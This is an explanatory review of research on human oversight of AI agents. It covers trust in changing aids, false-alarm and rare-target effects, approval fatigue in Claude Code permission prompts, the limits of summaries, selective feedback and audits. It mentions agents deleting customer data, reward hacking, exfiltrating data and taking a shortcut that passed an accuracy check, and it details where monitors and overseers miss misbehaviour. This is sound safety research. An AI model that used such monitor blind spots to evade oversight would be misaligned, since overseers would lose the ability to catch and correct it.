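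If players had followed every suggestion, they would have made good moves about 80% of the time before the change and 20% after it. In the first five puzzles after the change, they did hardly better than 20%. It takes time to establish that an adviser has failed, so this result doesn't necessarily show blind reliance. An observer who knew both success rates, saw whether each suggestion was good, and started with odds of 1 to 99 that the AI had switched would need about six puzzles on average to reach even odds, by the same calculation as for a monitor's alerts. The players had less information, because they learned only whether their own final move was good. That showed whether a suggestion was good if they had followed it, but often not if they had rejected it.

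The errors in the last five puzzles are harder to excuse. By then most players had enough evidence to start preferring their own moves, yet two-thirds of their final moves were still bad. Only four of the 48 players whose earlier scores were high enough for this analysis recovered, which Liu defines as returning to at least 90% of their own earlier performance.

That standard is very demanding, because the earlier performance included help from a good AI. A player who noticed the change at once and ignored every later suggestion would have played at their unaided level, and might still have counted as not recovered. Unaided play is a fairer standard for judging how well people adapted. Ten puzzles are also too few to show whether the players would have kept improving, and part of the rise from 20.8% to 32.8% could reflect when the AI happened to give its few good suggestions.

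Players may have kept following bad advice partly because they blamed themselves. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the chess experiment, poor AI performance lowered players' confidence in themselves, and that confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The university's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for the AI's failures, lose confidence, and keep relying on ineffective advice. In the bridge-design experiment, self-confidence fell after the AI's accuracy changed, whether it improved or declined.

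People who work with robots also seem to confuse the machine's performance with their own. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people guide a robot through difficult scenarios in which its autonomous mode became unreliable for a while. The drops in reliability changed how much people trusted the robot, when and how often they switched modes, and how they rated their own performance. Trust was more strongly related to people's own actions than to the robot's performance.

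People overseeing agents could easily blame themselves when a monitor misses something. Suppose an analyst reads a monitor's reassuring summary, closes the session, and learns a week later that the agent had deleted customer data. The analyst could conclude that the summaries have become worse, or that they should have read the transcript more carefully. The second conclusion leaves their opinion of the monitor unchanged, though it sounds more responsible. If it also makes them doubt their own reading of transcripts, they may rely on the summaries even more.

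### What an unchanged rating can hide

Researchers usually test whether people have noticed a change in an aid by asking them to rate it again, and people often give exactly the same rating as before. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people had an AI's help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each person completed ten trials of each task. In each trial, they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. Over the 7,200 trials, 67.3% of ratings were identical to the previous one, and 76.4% differed from it by less than five points.

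This does not mean that people learned nothing two-thirds of the time. The experiment's benchmark for sensible learning treats a person's starting belief as if it were a number of past observations:

new belief = (*S* × starting belief + number of correct answers) / (*S* + number of answers seen)

*S* is the number of observations the starting belief counts for. Biswas and colleagues estimated it from people's answers to hypothetical questions where they could, and otherwise mostly used 10. With *S* at 10 and a starting belief of 70%, one correct answer should raise the belief to 72.7%. A person who thinks in multiples of ten would still report 70. The belief would clearly round to 80 only after a third correct answer in a row, when it would reach 76.9%.

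A wrong answer should lower the belief from 70% to 63.6%, which rounds to 60. The same person would drop their rating by ten points after one failure but not change it after one success, even though they had learned from both in the same way. Rounding can make trust look easier to lose than to gain. In this experiment, reports were slightly less likely to change after a correct answer than after a wrong one, even after accounting for how surprising the answer was. Biswas and colleagues note that this difference could come from coarse reporting, real sensitivity to failures, or beliefs already near the top of the scale.

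People may also leave a rating unchanged because they are tired or see no reason to report a small change. Similarly, in the experiments with coloured rings, the effort of dragging a slider made people's estimates look more fixed than they were. The proportion of reports that changed fell from about 37% in the first three trials of a task to about 30% later. Fatigue could explain this, but so could learning, since each new outcome should change a well-informed belief less.

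On average, reports changed about half as much as they should have under the benchmark. This average combines many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed a lot, so it does not describe a typical response. Among reports that changed at all, the average change was about 95% of the benchmark amount. Selecting these reports also selects for larger changes, so the 95% figure does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn.

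Rounding probably does not explain all of the unchanged reports. The participants who never changed a report in 30 trials had received feedback just as surprising as everyone else's, and their beliefs were no more accurate to begin with. Their average error was about 30 points at both the start and the end of a task, while other participants reduced theirs from about 31 points to 21. If *S* is 10, ten answers should move a belief halfway to the accuracy a person has observed. For someone who is off by 30 points, that is a change of about 15 points, which rounding could not easily hide. These participants either ignored the evidence or did not report what they had learned.

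An organisation that surveys its overseers would face the same ambiguity. If 70% of them give a monitor the same rating before and after an update, their opinions may be unchanged or may have shifted by less than one step on the survey's scale. Asking how many of the next 100 alerts they expect to be correct could reveal smaller changes, though many people would still answer in round numbers.

### When ratings and behaviour part

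Even an accurate trust rating may not show what a person does. Holland and colleagues measured behaviour directly by recording how often participants switched answers when the aid disagreed with their first one. While rated trust stayed level, switching rose by about two percentage points per block in the group whose aid improved and fell by about three in the group whose aid declined. The difference between the groups was statistically clear, though neither trend was clear on its own.

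Final accuracy followed the aid's reliability much more strongly, but this is not good evidence that people adjusted. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and gives in to the aid on half of their disagreements, whatever its quality. If the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's, their final accuracy will be the average of their own accuracy and the aid's. It would rise from 60% with an aid that is right half the time to 85% with a perfect one, without any change in how they used the aid. The same objection applies to the first colour experiment, in which accuracy rose with the aid's reliability while trust fell. Similarly, a team of overseers might catch more incidents after a monitor improves, and its manager might wrongly conclude that they noticed the improvement.

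Workload and lack of time can make people's use of an aid differ from their trust in it. The two can also differ because a trust rating sums up a person's opinion of the aid, while a decision to follow it concerns one case. Participants may reject a trusted aid's advice when they see a picture clearly, or accept advice from an aid they don't trust because they blinked and missed the picture.

Trust ratings also depend on when they are taken. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust both while people were operating a robot and afterwards. Trust changed slowly, and ratings taken at the end of a run did not show the trust people had lost after early failures. Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control with the robot, independently of trust. A quarterly survey of overseers could likewise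 miss a loss of trust that lasted several weeks and affected hundreds of decisions.

Helping people judge their own performance more accurately may not change how they use AI advice. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice. A tutorial improved the self-assessments of those who had misjudged their performance, but people who took the tutorial did no better when the advice was wrong.

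Someone who ignores all advice looks well adapted when the advice is bad. In another of Liu's datasets, 244 people each made 24 judgments about art, five of them with misleading AI advice. On those five, accuracy fell from 51% before the advice to 34% after it. The people who coped best with the misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 judgments where the AI was right. Similarly, an overseer who had stopped opening alerts months ago would waste no time on false ones after a monitor got worse. To distinguish that overseer from one who had noticed the change, an organisation would also have to count the correct alerts each left unopened.

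## How do overseers respond to alerts, scores and summaries from AI agents?

An overseer with an alert queue decides whether to open each session that triggers an alert and whether to leave the others unread. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls acting on a warning "compliance" and holding back when there is no warning "reliance". Researchers also use "reliance" for acting on any signal, so "trusting silence" is a clearer name for holding back.

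A well-informed overseer would base the first decision on precision and the second on the share of unflagged sessions that are bad. When the base rate in the running example falls to 0.1%, precision drops to 4%, so the overseer should trust alerts less. The share of unflagged sessions that are bad also falls, from about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, so the overseer should trust the absence of an alert more.

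### What false alarms and misses do to people

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, gave students a visual detection task in a simulated production plant, aided by a warning indicator of varying validity. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to useless ones throughout the experiment. They found useless warnings hardest to ignore when these were part of the display they were judging. An overseer might likewise find it harder to disregard a poor severity flag inside a summary than one in a separate column.

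False alarms and misses have different effects. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to steady a drifting ball while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge showed a system failure in half of the 80 trials, and three of the four groups had an aid that sounded an alert when it detected one. Students knew in advance whether their aid was prone to false alarms or to misses, and a green or red flash after each trial showed whether they had answered correctly.

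| Aid | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed failures | Time to respond to a correct alert | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (to the failure itself) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

The detection score, d′, measures how well a person tells failures from normal readings, and higher is better. Students whose aid missed most failures still responded at once when it gave an alarm. Those whose aid gave many false alarms took about four times as long to respond as students with a perfect aid. They also had lower d′ scores than students with no aid.

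Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond to alerts more slowly or start to ignore them after many false alarms. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid mostly responded more slowly. They still reported a failure after 93% of its correct alerts, compared with 96% for the perfect aid. They probably took longer because they were checking the gauge, which is sensible when 44% of alerts are false. Checking added about a second. An overseer whose checks take twenty minutes each would have a much stronger reason to skip them.

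False alarms also seemed to make students trust the aid less when it was silent. Before any alert sounded, students with the false-alarm-prone aid controlled the ball worse than those with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge instead. They did not need to, because this aid never missed a failure. Misses, by contrast, did not slow responses to the miss-prone aid's alerts.

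The students may instead have looked at the gauge to prepare for an alert. The false-alarm-prone aid gave alerts in 72 of 80 trials, so they could expect to have to judge one within seconds. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that these students then took longer to decide, when preparation should have made them faster. The experiment had only about eight people in each group, too few to settle the question.

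*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found the same asymmetry with aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained one. A red cue meant the aid had found a 3, and a green cue meant it had not. For two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. Students in the 95% group were more willing to answer "no" after a green cue than when they had no cue, but students in the 75% group were not. For two other groups, the researchers varied the accuracy of the green cues instead, which did not change how students responded to red cues.

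Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may arise because people are more afraid of missing something, so any doubt about an aid makes them stop trusting its reassurance. Another proposed reason, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, doesn't explain this result well, because the students saw a cue on every trial and learned afterwards whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues also cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey that points partly the other way, in which a few misses were enough to reduce trust in the aid's silence, while precision had to fall further before people responded less to alerts.

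If overseers behave like the students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study, a fall in the base rate would lead them to see more false alerts and to trust the absence of an alert less, just as it was becoming more reliable. The students could examine every image themselves, but overseers can't read thousands of unflagged sessions. Their distrust might instead show up as worry, or as a few hours spent reading sessions that are almost all harmless.

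These experiments also give developers a reason to accept some extra misses in return for fewer false alarms when people have to handle the alerts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a trade-off. In an early version of the classifier, a fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage rechecked those flags along with any others the first stage had raised. Together the two stages blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but they missed 17% of real dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and every flag went to a person, adding the second stage would raise the share of flags that were correct from about 1% to 17%. Whether that is worth the extra misses depends on how much better people respond to the remaining alerts, which nobody has measured for this classifier.

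### Finding something rare

An overseer who opens the right session may still miss what is wrong with it. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found this tendency to miss rare targets more often in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and have had little success in reducing it.

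Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a test. The hospital's specialists had missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal screening than the six radiologists missed in the test, where half the cases had cancer. The six may also have been more alert because they knew they were being tested.

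Some of the extra misses come from reasonable judgment. When few cases are bad, a doubtful one is more likely to be harmless, so people who want to be right as often as possible should say "nothing there" more readily. An organisation looking for serious incidents may not want them to do this. People also fail to look directly at rare targets, and sometimes reject them even after looking.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose another cause. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity in most of the analyses. Dewis and colleagues conclude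 that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

Their explanation is less certain because rarity was clearly linked to more reported mind wandering only on trials that contained a target, and participants couldn't have known in advance which trials those would be. Seeing a rare T may have surprised some of them into realising that their minds had been wandering. If so, the reports partly reflect the target itself, not only participants' state of mind during the search.

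The rate that matters for an overseer is the share of bad cases among the sessions they read. In a queue of alerts, this share is the monitor's precision. At 31% precision, bad sessions are common enough that rarity should be a small problem, but at 4% it could be a serious one. A more precise monitor would therefore save overseers time and might also help them recognise misbehaviour.

Overseers who search unflagged sessions for the monitor's misses have a much harder task. In the running example, about 0.1% of these sessions are bad. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied targets this rare across millions of searches. Their main figures, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, come from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the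 time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The players saw many illegal items overall, but they missed the particular items that were rare. An overseer who often sees reward hacking might similarly overlook an agent quietly copying data to an outside server, if they have seen that only once or never. Someone reading a transcript has more time than someone scanning a picture and can search the text, so the 27% is not a forecast for overseers. But if overseers read 1,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong, they may be more reassured than they should be, because they may have missed some problems.

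### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's study of August 2026 is closer to agent oversight than any of these experiments. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before running commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm.

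The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and the auto-mode classifier 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of them caught the danger, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human review added almost nothing to the classifier in this study, although people often defend it as a backup for cases that an automatic check misses. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

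Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's blocking rate did not change. Boredom and mind wandering would explain the decline, but a habit of approving that grew stronger with every harmless prompt would explain it too. The decline could also partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command, and testers who had already handled 50 prompts by then may have been those who clicked fastest.

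Ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic earlier reported 93% and called the underlying problem "approval fatigue". A high approval rate alone does not show that people are careless. Probably fewer than 3% of commands deserve to be blocked, in which case even a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97%. The testers' results are much better evidence of how carefully people review, because the right answer was known in those cases.

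Users treat plans differently from permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Plans come up less often and give more detail about what the agent is going to do, so people may read them more carefully. Users may also reject safe plans because they prefer a different approach. The figure shows that people do not approve everything an agent proposes, but it does not show that they are good at finding dangerous plans.

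Many users have turned off some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed certain shell commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. This is an extreme form of the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms lead people to disregard warnings, although convenience alone could also lead someone to turn prompts off.

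A permission prompt is an extreme kind of alert because it appears for dangerous and harmless commands alike, so it doesn't help an overseer tell them apart. Testers who learned to pay little attention to the prompts were right that the prompts were uninformative, but they also stopped reading the commands inside them. A monitor's alert does carry information, and at a precision of 31% it would probably hold an overseer's attention far better. The study doesn't show how low precision has to fall before people start treating alerts like permission prompts.

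Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than many users, who would have to deal with a deleted database themselves. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command and did not learn from it, because approving it had no consequences. The study therefore measures attention and provides little evidence about how people learn a signal's reliability or notice that it has changed.

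The 89% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic gives no such rate for this test, but the early version's 0.4% suggests that the classifier was not succeeding by blocking indiscriminately. People also catch some dangerous actions. The early version was tested on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, some of which were included because an employee had refused permission. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

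Real sessions provide some weaker evidence in favor of auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Summaries that make sense

Overseers have more to judge in a summary than in a prompt, because they must decide whether the summary is true and complete. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its user a trace, a record of its steps with short summaries and screenshots.

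In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In a simpler task, ordering a pizza, one participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

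The second study compared three ways of condensing the trace: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements for the answer, with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the designs may explain little of the difference. Participants' written explanations are more informative than these rates. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

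The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that linked a checklist and a list of assumptions to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the trace for four and the new interface for the other four.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
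| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful gain in accuracy from the new interface. People judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface. That difference is two judgments out of 48, both on correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors.

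Participants were more confident in their wrong answers when they used the new interface. This result rests on 11 mistakes in each condition, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero, so it needs repeating with more people. The interval for the time saved includes zero, so the new interface may not have made people faster.

The design of the checklist could explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. A monitor that summarises an agent's reasoning without checking it against the agent's actions could create the same problem on a larger scale, because it would repeat the agent's mistakes clearly while appearing to be an independent source.

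Anthropic built its auto-mode classifier to read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these could lead it to approve a dangerous action. The classifier did worse on a test set of dangerous actions when Anthropic included the explanations and the results of the agent's commands. An overseer who reads a summary based on an agent's explanations lacks this protection. Mistaken explanations can be persuasive even without any attempt to deceive, as shown by the participants who found a wrong answer's steps "logical".

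Overseers can rarely read everything that AI agents write. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) mention a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They did their own fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well agents analyse data.

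One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

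In this case the scientists found an error by examining the agent's process that they could not see in its result, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants trusted wrong results because of the process. The level of detail probably explains the difference. An outline of the fly analysis such as "calculate the speeds, then compare them" would also have sounded fine. To find the problem, the scientists had to look at what the agent had done with the data and know that it was essential to average each fly separately.

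The laboratory's lead researcher also had a quicker check for another task, classifying a fly's leg movements. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. This check relies on the data and his knowledge of flies, not on the agent's account of its work. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent passes data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one.

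Passi and Singh's examples show what can go wrong with a summary or a plot, but not how common such problems are. The examples come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh give no figures for how often people caught the errors.

### What an overseer can learn from each signal

Participants in these studies saw alerts, prompts or descriptions of an agent's work, but none used a monitor's severity scores. A comparison of alerts, scores and summaries therefore has to rely partly on how each one works. The table shows what an overseer could learn if an investigation later established the truth about a session.

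| Signal | What the truth teaches the overseer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How often sessions with that score turn out to be bad | Why the monitor gave that score |
| Alert | Whether the alert was correct and, over many alerts, the precision | How far above the threshold the session was, and how close unflagged sessions came |
| Summary | Which of its statements were true | Evidence that the summary left out, unless the investigation happens to find it |

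Scores are easier to check against outcomes than alerts or summaries. An overseer can record each score beside the investigators' verdict and, after enough cases, see how often sessions scored 8 turned out to be bad. Overseers can also use scores to decide which alerts to open first. Suppose a monitor scores sessions from 0 to 10 and raises an alert at 7 or above. Of 100 alerts, 25 have scores of 9 or 10, and 60% of these are correct. The other 75 have scores of 7 or 8, and 20% of these are correct, so 30% of all the alerts are correct. An overseer who has time to open 25 alerts will find 15 bad sessions by opening those with the highest scores, compared with seven or eight on average without seeing the scores.

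Scores can also reveal changes that an alert queue doesn't show. If a new agent model makes misbehaviour harder to recognise, sessions that would once have scored 7 may score 5 or 6 and no longer trigger alerts. An overseer with only the queue would just see fewer alerts, but one with scores might notice a cluster just below the threshold and have someone investigate a few of those sessions. If the monitor works reasonably well, bad sessions should be more common there than among unflagged sessions in general, so the investigators would be less likely to waste their time or overlook misbehaviour.

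Overseers have more to learn about scores than about alerts. Fifty verdicts would give a rough estimate of an alert's precision, but if they were spread evenly over the 11 scores from 0 to 10, each score would have fewer than five. Grouping the scores into three or four bands would help but lose some detail. The record of verdicts also becomes misleading if a developer changes what the scores mean.

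Summaries are the hardest to tally, since no two are alike. But an overseer can check a summary without waiting for an investigation, by choosing a statement and finding the relevant step in the transcript. A false statement is immediate evidence against the summary. Omissions are harder to find this way, because there is no statement to look up. For example, if the summary of the fruit-fly analysis had said that the agent calculated average speeds and obtained a result within the expected range, both statements would have been true.

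Feedback only on whether the final answer was correct would not have helped either. An overseer who trusted the summary would have learned that the answer had passed, and would have had slightly more reason to trust the next summary.

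## Can overseers notice a change if they rarely learn whether the signal was right?

In most experiments on changing cues, participants learned the truth after every trial. Overseers learn it for only a small share of sessions, and usually not a random share. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what people can learn about an AI adviser when nobody tells them whether it was right.

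### Good and bad advisers

In each of four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the person's original answer. The table shows how often people then switched to the AI adviser's answer.

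| Experiment | People's view of their fifth answer | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
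| 4 (140 adults) | Sure, half of them correct | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People followed the good advisers more than the bad ones when they got feedback. The adviser's record made no clear difference without feedback, and the gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be chance.

In that experiment, two-thirds of people gave up a correct fifth answer they had felt sure about when an adviser that had been right four times disagreed with them. Overseers could make the same mistake the first time a reliable monitor fails.

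Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it when they see failures. On the first question of the fourth experiment, people accepted the AI's answer in 83% of disagreements. But the third experiment suggests that feedback can also build trust, since people followed the good adviser 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without it.

People without feedback noticed some of the adviser's errors. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they took its advice 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also rated the always-right adviser as making fewer mistakes. Yet on the fifth question they followed both advisers equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude, without outside confirmation,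 that the adviser is unreliable. An overseer might likewise correct a monitor's mistake in one session and trust the monitor just as much in the next.

Each person had only five short conversations and earned nothing extra for correct answers. The adviser's accuracy also stayed the same throughout, so the experiments did not test whether people notice a good adviser getting worse. Still, if people can't distinguish advisers that are always right from advisers that are always wrong, they are unlikely to notice a modest decline.

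The design also kept people from judging the adviser by how often it agreed with them, a clue people often use. In every group, the adviser agreed with the person on exactly two of the first four questions. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in which people learned how good their advisers were without feedback. In the first, people estimated the dates of historical events and could recognize a poor adviser by a wildly wrong date. Overseers may have clues like these, but the clues may also mislead them.

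### What the alert queue leaves out

Overseers usually get selective feedback, learning the truth about only some cases, typically those they chose to investigate. An overseer who opens only flagged sessions finds out which alerts were correct and can eventually notice a change in precision, but never sees the misses, because those are all in unflagged sessions.

Suppose the hit rate of the monitor in the running example falls from 90% to 50%. The table compares this with a fall in the number of bad sessions.

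| Per 10,000 sessions | Starting point | Hit rate falls to 50% | Bad sessions fall to about 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| False alerts | 198 | 198 | 199 |
| Precision | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Bad sessions missed | 10 | 50 | 6 |

An overseer who investigated every alert would see almost exactly the same queue whether the agents were behaving better or the monitor was missing half of their misbehaviour. They could tell that something had changed, but not which explanation was right. The same doubt arose when OpenAI's count of flags fell by half between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

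In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued that people can stay confident in poor judgment when they see the outcomes of only some of their decisions. Suppose half of the applicants for a job would do well, and a manager hires the 10% who interview best. Even if interview impressions correlate only .3 with later performance, about 71% of those hired will do well. The manager sees many successes and never finds out how many of the rejected applicants would have succeeded.

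Overseers who open only flagged sessions can be misled even more, because every bad session they see is one the monitor caught. To them, the monitor's hit rate appears to be 100% both before and after the monitor gets worse.

Einhorn and Hogarth also pointed out that acting on a judgment can change the outcome. An overseer who halts a flagged session may never learn whether the agent would have done harm, and could mistake a false alert for a correct one.

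People may fail to correct for how cases were selected even when they know about the selection. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased but still drew false conclusions from them.

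### Filling in the missing outcomes

Elwin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that selective feedback did not impair people's performance in a simple decision task. People partly reconstructed their memories from their general knowledge of the task, rather than relying only on the outcomes they had seen. On this account, someone who never learns how a case turned out fills in the result they expected.

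An overseer who does this would treat every unflagged session as harmless. They would be right about 999 times in 1,000 at first, and still right 194 times in 195 after the hit rate falls to 50%. The outcomes they fill in are therefore usually correct, but they hide the change because the overseer bases them on beliefs about the old monitor.

Other experiments partly support this account. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) reports an experiment in which some people got feedback only when they decided to act, as employers learn only about the applicants they hire. After 300 trials, these people did only slightly worse than others who always got feedback. When 20% of cases were positive, they ended up choosing about as many cases as the others but took longer to reach that number.

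In *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback* (2018), people screened imaginary passengers and learned the truth only about those they searched. They again performed slightly worse than participants with full feedback. When only 10% of passengers were positive cases, they also searched more passengers than participants with full feedback did, apparently to learn. This is encouraging, but searching takes little effort in the laboratory, and missed sessions are much rarer than one in ten.

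Unlike those two experiments, the gambling experiment by Konstantinidis and colleagues was about noticing a change. Its 525 participants each chose 100 times between a guaranteed 250 points and a gamble that gave either 500 points or nothing. In two of the three versions, the chance of winning the gamble rose or fell by one percentage point per trial, so the better choice changed halfway through. Some participants saw only the result of their own choice, while others also saw what the other option would have given.

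People chose the declining gamble 55% of the time and the improving one 35% of the time, although a player who always knew the odds would have chosen each about half the time. Reacting a little late to the change would push the first figure above 50% and the second below it, but the second is three times as far from 50%. Ordinary caution may explain some of that difference, because people also came to prefer the guaranteed points when the gamble never changed. Showing people the results of both options raised gambling only from 44% to 47% overall, and they still stayed with the guaranteed points for too long when the gamble improved.

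An overseer who has stopped opening a poor monitor's alerts would see when the monitor improves if they were sent the verdicts on alerts that colleagues opened. The experiment suggests they might still be slow to respond. People who relied more on recent outcomes adapted better to both kinds of change, so showing recent verdicts separately from the long-run record might help.

### Reading unflagged sessions at random

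To find out why the queue has shrunk, someone has to check sessions the monitor did not flag. A random audit will find one missed case in about 195 unflagged sessions if the hit rate has fallen to 50%, but one in about 1,700 if the number of bad sessions has fallen instead.

An audit of 600 sessions would usually show whether the hit rate has fallen or the agents are behaving better. If the hit rate has fallen, the auditor should find about three bad sessions and has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the agents are behaving better, the auditor has a 71% chance of finding none and only about a 0.5% chance of finding three or more.

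At twenty minutes a session, this would take one person five working weeks. People often miss some of what they're looking for when it is rare, and an auditor who recognised only half of the bad sessions would have to read about 1,200 sessions to find the same number.

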